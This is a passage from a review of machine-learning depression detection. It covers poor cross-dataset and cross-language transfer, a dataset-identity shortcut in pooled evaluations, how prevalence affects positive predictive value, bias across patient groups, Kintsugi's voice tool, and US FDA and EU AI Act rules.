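The questionnaire scores reported in *Do Depressive Facial Patterns Transfer Across Cultures and Contexts?* (Sadeghi, Richer and colleagues, 2026) suggest why this count is 86 when other papers have 66. Of the 209 people labelled "not depressed", 20 scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8, and adding them to the 66 gives 86. Flagging any of these 20 people as depressed therefore counts as an error under the original labels, even though they meet the usual cut-off.

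Most papers on E-DAIC report results for its official test set of 56 people. Ishikawa and Duke's comparison of 96 simple systems shows that rankings on this set mean little. The systems covered eight combinations of signals, two ways of summarising an interview and six kinds of classifier. The best system in cross-validation ranked twentieth on the official test, and none of the top three in cross-validation was in the top three on the test. About a quarter of all pairwise comparisons between systems reversed between the two evaluations.

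The apparent winner ranked first in only 32.3% of the resampled test sets, and its 95% range was first to nineteenth place. Some of this variation in rank may come from how the dataset is divided. By the original labels, 30% of the people in the test set are depressed, compared with 22% in the rest of the dataset.

### A new dataset in the same language

The study by Menne and colleagues tested a speech model at a second German clinic with little else changed, since both sites used the same storytelling task and DSM-5 diagnoses. The model, trained in Aachen, had an AUC of only 0.63 in Oldenburg, where it flagged 19 of the 20 patients as depressed but also 13 of the 19 controls.

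A model that used only age, sex and years of education did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.67. After Menne and colleagues removed the effects of age and education from the speech features, the speech model's AUC fell to 0.59, and its confidence interval included chance. Besides being recorded at a different clinic, the Oldenburg participants were more than ten years older on average, and the patients there had milder symptoms.

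Ishikawa and Duke ran a similar test in Chinese. They took the text-only system that had scored about 0.95 on new people from CMDC and applied it unchanged to other datasets, including PDCH, 62 Chinese consultations with Hamilton (HAMD) ratings. The table also includes two datasets in other languages.

| Tested on | Language | People | Macro-F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MODMA | Chinese | 36 | 0.265 | 0.672 |
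| PDCH, HAMD of 8 or more | Chinese | 62 | 0.127 | 0.564 |
| PDCH, HAMD of 17 or more | Chinese | 62 | 0.361 | 0.442 |
| PDCH, HAMD of 24 or more | Chinese | 62 | 0.446 | 0.422 |
| E-DAIC | English | 275 | 0.238 | 0.579 |
| ANDROIDS | Italian | 116 | 0.420 | 0.468 |

Most of these macro-F1 scores are what a model would get by giving everyone the same answer. The E-DAIC score is exactly the result of labelling all 275 people depressed. The three PDCH scores match labelling all 62 people not depressed, if 9, 35 and 50 of them fell below the three cut-offs. In that case, the rise from 0.127 to 0.446 would come only from raising the cut-off, which makes "not depressed" the right answer for more people.

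A badly placed threshold could cause this even if the model still ranked people correctly, but the AUCs show that the model mostly failed to rank them correctly. The highest AUC, 0.672 on MODMA, comes from only 36 people and isn't clearly different from chance.

The best same-language result for voice comes from a model released by Kintsugi, which was trained on a much larger set of about 35,000 people. Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, applied the model to English interviews without any adjustment. Its AUC was 0.706 on DAIC-WOZ and 0.708 on E-DAIC, which is clearly better than chance but lower than the 0.788 that Kintsugi's team reported on its own test speakers. The DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC results are not independent, because E-DAIC is an extension of DAIC-WOZ.

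### A new language or task

Ishikawa and Duke also reproduced a system for ANDROIDS that combines audio with text and has a macro-F1 of 0.955 on new people from that dataset. The table shows each part's macro-F1 on people recorded elsewhere, with AUC in brackets.

| Tested on | Audio | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMDC | 0.647 (0.768) | 0.400 (0.288) | 0.400 (0.630) |
| E-DAIC | 0.250 (0.518) | 0.243 (0.553) | 0.238 (0.524) |
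| MODMA | 0.390 (0.482) | 0.265 (0.378) | 0.265 (0.425) |
| PDCH | 0.472 (0.625) | 0.424 (0.468) | 0.503 (0.520) |

The text part uses a language model built for Italian, so its failure on Chinese and English is weak evidence about text in general. The more useful result is that the combination had a lower AUC than its better part on all four datasets. On CMDC, the audio part ranked people fairly well (AUC 0.768), but adding the text part reduced the AUC to 0.630 and gave the same macro-F1 as labelling everyone not depressed. Someone who saw only the combined decisions would not have known that the audio part still worked.

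The audio result on CMDC is one of the few signs that a voice model can work in another language. But the same model was no better than chance on MODMA, which is also in Chinese, so language alone can't explain where it works.

In *Layer-wise Cross-Lingual Depression Detection from Speech*, Pattanayak, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in both directions between E-DAIC (English) and MODMA (Mandarin). They trained several classifiers on the output of WavLM, which had been pretrained on English speech. Two simple classifiers trained on English speakers found none of the five depressed people in the Mandarin test set. A neural network found three, but also flagged three of the five healthy people as depressed.

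That test can't show how much the change of language mattered, because even simple classifiers trained on Mandarin did little better than chance on the same ten people, with AUCs of about 0.54. In the other direction, classifiers trained on Mandarin and tested on English speakers had F1 scores of 0.18 to 0.51 for the depressed group, compared with 0.59 to 0.66 for those trained on English.

A larger version of WavLM did better within English but generally worse on Mandarin. Pattanayak and colleagues suggest that it had specialised more in the sounds of English. This is plausible, but ten speakers are too few to establish it.

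### Video and brain recordings

There is little evidence on whether video models work on people recorded elsewhere. Sadeghi and colleagues compared E-DAIC with recordings of 251 people from a German trial, about half of whom had a depressive disorder. The trial participants watched videos of themselves, read emotional words and practised ways of regulating their feelings. The two datasets differed in language, task and depression label, but had the same 882 measurements of facial muscles, gaze and head position.

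The best model trained on the German recordings had an AUC of 0.70 on E-DAIC's 56 test participants, compared with 0.58 for a model trained on E-DAIC itself. But 0.70 was the highest of 28 results from different tasks, labels and amounts of training data. The average was about 0.61, so facial patterns learned from one dataset seem to be of some use in the other, but not much.

One model had a perfect AUC of 1.00 on German participants, but it was tested on at most 13 of them. Its macro-F1 was 0.33, about what it would get by giving everyone the same answer. In the larger pooled group, the AUC was 0.57.

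Predicting severity was even harder. The model whose predictions best matched E-DAIC's PHQ-8 scores had a CCC of 0.21 and was off by an average of 8.9 points on a 24-point scale.

For fNIRS, the strongest evidence is still the Japanese study that set a rule at one hospital and tested it at six others. It used the same language and task throughout, and it separated MDD from other disorders, not depressed people from healthy ones. Neither Shan and colleagues' study nor C-MIND included an outside test, so their fNIRS scores don't show how well their methods would work with another device or at another hospital.

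### When recognising the dataset is enough

Researchers sometimes pool several small datasets to get a larger sample. If the datasets contain different shares of depressed people, a model can appear to detect depression by identifying which dataset a recording comes from and giving higher scores to everyone in the dataset with more depression. Testing the model on speakers it wasn't trained on doesn't prevent this, because those speakers still come from the same datasets.

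Polak, Dudek and Hemmerling (2026), in *A Corpus-Only AUC Diagnostic for Pooled Speech-Based Depression Detection*, worked out how large the advantage can be. They imagine a predictor that knows only each person's dataset and uses the share of depressed people in that dataset as the person's score. Its AUC is

AUC_corpus = [Σ P_j × N_k (where p_j > p_k) + ½ Σ P_j × N_k (where p_j = p_k)] / (P × N)

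Here P_j is the number of depressed people in dataset j, N_k is the number of non-depressed people in dataset k, and p is the share of depressed people in a dataset. P and N are the totals across all datasets. The first sum counts the pairs in which the depressed person gets the higher score. The second counts ties, including every pair from the same dataset, as half a pair each.

Suppose dataset A has 50 depressed people and 50 others, while dataset B has 10 depressed people and 90 others. Everyone in A gets a score of 0.5 and everyone in B gets 0.1. There are 60 × 140 = 8,400 pairs of a depressed and a non-depressed person:

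- In 50 × 90 = 4,500 pairs, the depressed person is from A and the other is from B, so the ranking is right.
- In 50 × 50 + 10 × 90 = 3,400 pairs, both people are from the same dataset and tie.
- In 10 × 50 = 500 pairs, the depressed person is from B and the other is from A, so the ranking is wrong.

The AUC is (4,500 + 1,700) / 8,400 = 0.74, even though the predictor gives everyone in the same dataset the same score. If both datasets had the same share of depressed people, every pair would tie and the AUC would be 0.5.

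Polak and colleagues applied the formula to five speech datasets with 590 people in English, Italian and Mandarin. The share of depressed people ranged from 11% to 52%, so predicting depression only from which dataset a person belongs to gives an AUC of 0.697. A simple classifier identified the correct dataset for at least 97.5% of people, whichever of six sets of speech features it used.

They then trained depression classifiers on the same features. With the datasets pooled, AUCs ranged from 0.63 to 0.73. When they held out one dataset at a time, the AUCs fell to between 0.43 and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

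Two further experiments tested whether the shortcut contributed to that gap. First, the researchers shuffled the depression labels within each dataset, which removed any real link between speech and depression but kept the share of people labelled depressed the same. Pooled testing still gave AUCs about 0.06 higher than testing on held-out datasets. Second, they removed people until 19% of each dataset was depressed. The gap fell from 0.206 to 0.023 for WavLM features and from 0.113 to −0.032 for eGeMAPS. Removing a similar number of people without changing the shares had almost no effect.

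The shortcut therefore clearly matters, but its exact contribution is uncertain. Polak and colleagues warn against subtracting 0.697 from a model's AUC, or treating the whole gap as the effect of the shortcut, because the two kinds of test also weighted the training data differently. The shortcut also doesn't explain why the models failed on held-out datasets. Those datasets also differed in language, task and label, and two of them had only 10 or 11 depressed people.

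Training on pooled data is not in itself the problem. Chen, Tan and colleagues reported a separate score for each of their five datasets, so recognising which dataset a recording came from could not help their system rank people within that dataset.

### Do some systems transfer well?

Some papers report much better results across datasets. *DepressLLM* (2025) describes a language model further trained on people's written or spoken accounts of their lives. Its AUC on DAIC-WOZ was 0.880 with the usual PHQ-8 cut-off of 10, but GPT-4.1 reached 0.875 without that training. The good result therefore comes almost entirely from a general-purpose model's ability to interpret interviews in which people discuss their symptoms. That ability is useful, but it isn't evidence that patterns learned from one depression dataset carry over to another.

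*MLlm-DR* (2025) provides somewhat better evidence. It describes a system trained on Chinese interviews from CMDC and tested on E-DAIC, with the text translated. Its F1 score was 0.68, the same as for LLaMA-3-8B, a language model without that training, but it agreed more closely with the real severity scores, with a CCC of 0.69 compared with 0.54. The Chinese training seems to have helped the system judge how severe symptoms were, but not decide who was depressed.

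*Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) reports that models trained on English datasets mostly scored above 70% to 80% on other datasets. Only one of the three English datasets it names, DAIC-WOZ, concerns depression, and the other two concern Alzheimer's disease. Models trained on MODMA transferred poorly.

The scores also look higher because they are weighted F1, which counts the larger group more. On a dataset with E-DAIC's original labels, a model that called everyone "not depressed" would therefore score 66%.

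The strongest results on people recorded elsewhere come from general-purpose language models and from a voice model trained on tens of thousands of people. Models trained on one small dataset have done much worse, even when their scores on that dataset were nearly perfect.

### Are these tests too harsh?

Transfer tests are arguably unfair to models trained on small datasets, because a model trained to predict psychiatrists' diagnoses from one set of questions may be tested on a dataset with different questions and self-reported labels. A clinic could instead keep the original questions and type of label, and adjust the model's threshold using data from some of its own patients.

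The best support for this argument comes from Wiley and colleagues, who tested the Kintsugi voice model on 136 pregnant women in the United States. Each woman had filled in the PHQ-8 and a modified version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale. On the same recordings, the model's AUC was 0.510 against the PHQ-8, which is about chance, and 0.645 against the Edinburgh scale, which is modest.

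A possible reason is that the PHQ-8 covers tiredness, sleep and appetite, which pregnancy also affects, while the Edinburgh scale focuses on feelings. The model's scores correlated most strongly with crying, but only at 0.26. Wiley and colleagues had not planned the comparison, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.02 to 0.25. They also had to rescore the Edinburgh scale's non-standard answer options, so the result needs repeating.

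The speaking task may also matter. The AUC against the Edinburgh scale was 0.653 when the women talked about their pregnancy, 0.597 when they talked about something else and 0.544 when they read a passage aloud. Wiley and colleagues did not test whether these differences could be due to chance.

Other results suggest that mismatched labels are only part of the problem. Sadeghi and colleagues repeated their tests after relabelling the German participants with the PHQ-8, so that both datasets used the same cut-off. For models trained on all the German participants, the average AUC on E-DAIC rose only from 0.62 to 0.64. Menne and colleagues kept the language, task and type of diagnosis the same, and their model still transferred poorly.

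Adjusting the threshold would help a model that ranks people correctly but flags too many or too few of them. It can't help when the AUC is close to 0.5, as it was in most of Ishikawa and Duke's transfer tests. Real use may be no easier than these tests. A clinic that used a voice model developed on the general public to assess pregnant women would face the same problem that Wiley and colleagues found, and could not detect it from the model's scores.

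A fairer test would keep the task, language and label the same and change only the clinic, with groups of similar age and severity at both sites. It would also need far more people than the 39 in Oldenburg.

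## What would a clinic need to know before relying on such a system?

The share of a system's positive results that are correct depends on how common depression is among the people tested. Depression is far more common in most study samples than in the general public, so a clinic could put too much trust in a positive result even if the system worked equally well at every hospital.

### How often is a positive result right?

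Suppose a system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. The probability that a person it flags is depressed is its precision, which clinicians call the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In C-MIND, 51% of the participants had depression, so the PPV would be 0.408 / (0.408 + 0.098), or 81%. The World Health Organization estimates that 5.7% of adults have depression. At that rate, the PPV would be 0.0456 / (0.0456 + 0.1886), or about 20%. The table shows the results of testing 1,000 people with the same system.

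| Share with depression | Depressed people flagged | Other people flagged | Positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (adults in general) | 46 | 189 | about 20% |
| 20% (a hypothetical clinic) | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 51% (C-MIND) | 408 | 98 | 81% |

For half of its positive results to be correct among adults in general, the system would need a specificity of about 95%. Its negative results look more reliable, since only 11 of the 765 people it cleared would be depressed, but this is mostly because depression is uncommon.

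A clinic should also compare the system with a questionnaire. Measured against semi-structured interviews, the PHQ-9 has a sensitivity and specificity of about 85%, which gives a PPV of 26% in the general population. A system at 80% would therefore do slightly worse than the PHQ-9, which takes a few minutes to fill in.

A clinic could use the system first and then give the PHQ-9 to everyone it flagged. In that case, 67 people would be positive on both, and 39 of them (58%) would be depressed. But one step or the other would miss 18 of the 57 depressed people. The 58% figure assumes that the two tests make independent errors, which is unlikely for a model trained to predict PHQ-9 scores.

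### Patients who resemble depressed people

These calculations assume that specificity stays at 80% in a clinic. It would probably be lower, because many studies measure it on healthy volunteers, while clinic patients without depression often have other problems. Anxiety, grief, exhaustion and Parkinson's disease can all slow speech or flatten expression. Someone whose depression is partly treated may also fall between the two groups that the model learned to separate.

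In a hypothetical clinic of 1,000 patients, 200 are depressed, 400 are well and 400 have a condition that resembles depression. A system flags 160 of the depressed patients. If its specificity is 80% for the well group but only 50% for the group with similar conditions, it also flags 280 people who are not depressed. Only 36% of the people it flags are depressed (its PPV), compared with 50% if specificity were 80% for both groups.

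Diagnostic systems can be much less accurate on cases that clinicians are unsure about. One example is EarliPoint, a device for diagnosing autism that tracks children's gaze while they watch videos. Moen (2026), in *can a chatbot diagnose you?*, reports that its sensitivity was 71% and its specificity 80.7% in 475 children. For the children whose diagnosis expert clinicians were uncertain about, the figures were 56.3% and 68.1%. A coin toss's sensitivity and specificity add up to 100%, so the device's margin over chance fell from about 52 points to 24. Autism is a different problem, but depression datasets tend to leave out uncertain cases.

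Few depression studies include realistic comparison groups, and studies with such groups report modest results, such as AUCs of just under 0.8 among cancer patients in Wuhan. Japan's fNIRS test, which is meant to distinguish depression from bipolar disorder and schizophrenia, matched psychiatrists' diagnoses much less often in routine care than in research.

According to the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), a participant at the committee's November 2025 meeting asked Grace Chang, Kintsugi's chief executive, how objective measures could distinguish conditions with similar symptoms. Chang answered that the voice captures physiological differences between conditions. But Kintsugi's machine-learning team later described a model whose depression and anxiety scores were almost perfectly correlated.

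The committee also discussed a hypothetical product that would diagnose and treat depression without a clinician. Moen reports that the committee concluded that diagnosis requires ruling out other conditions, judging severity and detecting suicidality, and that AI systems could not yet do these reliably. The PHQ-8 labels in DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC leave out self-harm, so a model trained only on those labels cannot learn from them which participants were at risk of suicide.

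### Are the errors spread evenly?

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups, as it did for Kintsugi's earlier voice tool, which flagged women more readily than men. Suppose the tool's error rates for each sex held for diagnosed depression, and that 5.7% of each sex had it. Among 1,000 women, the tool would miss 15 of the 57 with depression and wrongly flag 293 others. Among 1,000 men, it would miss 23 of the 57 and wrongly flag 152 others. Of the people flagged, 13% of the women and 18% of the men would have depression.

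Lowering the threshold for men would catch more of the depressed men but also raise more false alarms. A clinic could make that choice deliberately only if the developer had published results for each sex.

Age and ethnicity can affect the measurements, as with face tracking in older people and fNIRS readings taken through dark, thick hair. Accent is likely to be a problem for transcripts. People corrected C-MIND's transcripts by hand, but a clinic would probably use uncorrected output from speech-recognition software. If the software made more errors with some accents, the text model would receive less accurate transcripts for those speakers.

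Any system that uses speech may fail in a language it wasn't developed for. Kintsugi described its tool to the FDA as "language-agnostic", but its large published evaluation took place in the United States and Canada. Other voice models have often failed when researchers tested them in a new language.

There is little direct evidence on whether combining signals narrows or widens these gaps, but either is mathematically possible. Suppose two uncorrelated signals each separate depressed from non-depressed people by one standard deviation, with the threshold halfway between their averages. Suppose also that both signals score one group, such as women, 0.3 standard deviations too high.

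| System | False alarms, men | False alarms, women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 31% | 42% | 11 points |
| Two signals, both biased | 24% | 39% | 15 points |
| Two signals, one biased | 24% | 31% | 7 points |

Combining the signals reduces false alarms for everyone, but if both signals are biased against the same group of patients, it widens the gap in false alarms between that group and others. Averaging reduces random noise but not the shared bias, so the bias becomes larger relative to the noise. If only one signal is biased, averaging it with the other reduces the bias.

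A clinic would therefore need the complete system's error rates for each group, and measuring them requires a large test set. Even with 100 depressed men and 100 depressed women, and a sensitivity of about 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference in sensitivity between men and women is about 11 percentage points. C-MIND's test set had about 17 patients in total.

### Has anyone used these tools with patients?

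Kintsugi came closest to bringing a voice test for depression into ordinary care in the United States. Its software ran in the background of a telehealth call, analysed 20 seconds of speech and sent the clinician a signal to ask further questions. The company wanted FDA authorisation and met the agency four times between 2022 and 2025 to agree on the design of its studies. According to a trial registration published by Veeva, participants complete a video-recorded diagnostic interview, then the PHQ-9 and an anxiety questionnaire.

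Kintsugi's slides refer to a lower bound of 75% for both sensitivity and specificity, apparently the target for the main study. If this means the bottom of the 95% confidence interval, the tool would have to identify about 84 of 100 depressed people. In the company's published evaluations, the tool had reached only about 71% to 74%, though it was compared with a questionnaire instead of an interview.

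Chang argued that even a tool that gave no result for 35% of people would increase screening 15-fold, because fewer than 4% of US primary care visits include screening. But that estimate includes wrong results. If 1,000 people used the tool, 650 would get a result. If 5.7% of those 650 were depressed and the tool had a sensitivity and specificity of 75%, it would correctly flag 28 people and wrongly flag 153, and clinicians would have to follow up all 181.

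Kintsugi closed before the FDA could decide on its tool, so its closure is not evidence that the FDA found the tool inaccurate. *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026), an article by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, reports that Kintsugi spent $16 million on regulatory work and never filed the application. In her farewell letter, *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang writes that the company "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo Clearance", which could suggest that it was cleared. Because the company released its models, outside researchers can now test them, as Wiley and colleagues did with pregnant women.

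A more limited use is in drug trials, where software checks clinicians' ratings. Fodor and colleagues, who work for the clinical-trial company Clario, built their transcript system on 1,602 recorded interviews. It estimates the severity of each symptom and compares the estimate with the clinician's rating. It can ignore disagreements no larger than its usual error, since these may be its own mistakes rather than the clinician's. A false alarm here leads to a second review of a recording, which is far less serious than a wrong diagnosis.

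Researchers are planning larger prospective studies, which follow people forward from the time of testing. *Comprehensive artificial intelligence-assisted mental health program for university students in China (CAMPUS)* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-year study at seven universities that will combine questionnaires with behavioural and physiological measurements. The study will compare models that combine signals with models that use only one, and test them on data from universities left out of training.

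The CAMPUS label for depression will be a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that the models can diagnose depression. Their eight planned randomised trials are designed to test treatments such as exercise and cognitive behavioural therapy, not whether AI screening itself helps students. In the United States, *USC researchers to develop AI-powered platform to predict depression* (2026) announced a Keck School of Medicine project to collect brain, sleep and smartphone data from students with depression. The project has no results yet.

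No study reviewed here shows that an automated depression assessment improved patients' health. Kintsugi's slides quote a customer who credited the tool with earlier detection and a 19-fold return on investment, but they describe no control group. To find out whether such a tool helps, researchers would have to randomly assign clinics or patients to use it or not, then compare how depressed the patients were months later. Even an accurate tool might not improve patients' health if clinicians ignored its results or had no treatment to offer.

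Such evidence is rare across medical AI. Shroff (2026) reports in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices authorised by the FDA were linked to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

### What US regulators require

US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing a disease. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), an FDA briefing for a November 2025 meeting, states that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of them for mental health. This seems to conflict with the agency's own list. By September 2026 the list included six AI aids for diagnosing autism, which the briefing counts as a mental illness, but none for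 diagnosing depression.

Some software that advises clinicians is exempt from device rules. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says that exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let the clinician independently check the basis for its recommendation. Its examples of software that is still a device include a program that diagnoses bronchitis from people reciting sentences and one that detects bleeding in the brain from near-infrared images. Ordinary pictures also count as medical images when software analyses them for a medical purpose. By the same reasoning, software that diagnoses depression from voice, facial video or fNIRS would be a device.

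A transcript tool for clinicians might qualify for the exemption if it listed the symptoms a patient had mentioned and showed the supporting passages. One that returned only a probability of depression probably would not, because the clinician couldn't check how it reached that number. The FDA also recommends that exempt software tell clinicians about missing or corrupted inputs and about groups it hasn't been tested on. Software that gives such recommendations directly to patients is a device.

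These rules apply to a product claimed to detect depression even if it is called a wellness app. In *General Wellness* (2026), the FDA allows wellness products to carry claims about relaxation or stress and to suggest seeing a professional. But that suggestion may not name a disease, and the product may not be presented as a way to screen for, diagnose or monitor one.

A new kind of device usually goes through the De Novo route, which is for products with no authorised equivalent. In the presentation *FDA Perspective*, FDA official Gupta (2025) explains what developers of mental health diagnostics should consider. They have to define how they establish the true diagnosis, and the evidence they need depends on what the device is for. For example, a severity measure should be stable when repeated, while a monitoring tool may need recordings of the same patients over time. Gupta says that combining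 several sources of data may improve a diagnosis, but that reviewers need to understand the basis for combining them.

The FDA's TEMPO pilot lets patients use some devices for chronic conditions, including depression and anxiety, before the agency has authorised them. By late August 2026 it had four participants. The two mental health products described in Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot* provide or support treatment and do not detect depression. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not yet evaluated whether the selected devices work, so taking part is not evidence of accuracy.

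The rules for language models may still change. In a discussion paper published in August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked how it should assess the risks of generative AI devices and monitor them after release.

### Europe's rules on emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as the voice or face, in workplaces and education, with a narrow exception for medical and safety purposes. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines list a system for detecting burnout or depression in these settings as an example of what remains banned. The ban does not cover analysing only the text someone wrote, because text is not biometric data.

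A hospital has more freedom. Where emotion recognition is legal, the act generally classes it as high-risk and requires the user to tell people when it is being used on them. It is less clear whether diagnosing depression counts as emotion recognition, since depression is a disorder that lasts for weeks.

A diagnostic tool would fall under the EU's medical device rules, which generally require an outside body to certify software that informs a diagnosis. The AI Act, as adopted, also classes AI devices that need this certification as high-risk, with duties covering data quality, human oversight and accuracy. For medical devices, those duties don't apply before August 2027.

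### What patients should be told

Kintsugi advertised its tool as "invisible to the patient", which is convenient for a busy clinic, but patients can't refuse a test they don't know about. They may also speak less openly once they learn software is assessing how they sound. A clinic should therefore ask before recording, explain who will see the result and offer the same care to people who decline.

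A patient whose recordings are stolen can't change their voice or face the way they could change a password. Yeh and colleagues found that a model can still identify a speaker from the features extracted from a recording, so deleting the recording and keeping only the features doesn't solve this problem. Stored features could also reveal other conditions that affect speech, such as Parkinson's disease. Brain recordings could likewise be analysed later for disorders that the patient never agreed to be tested for.
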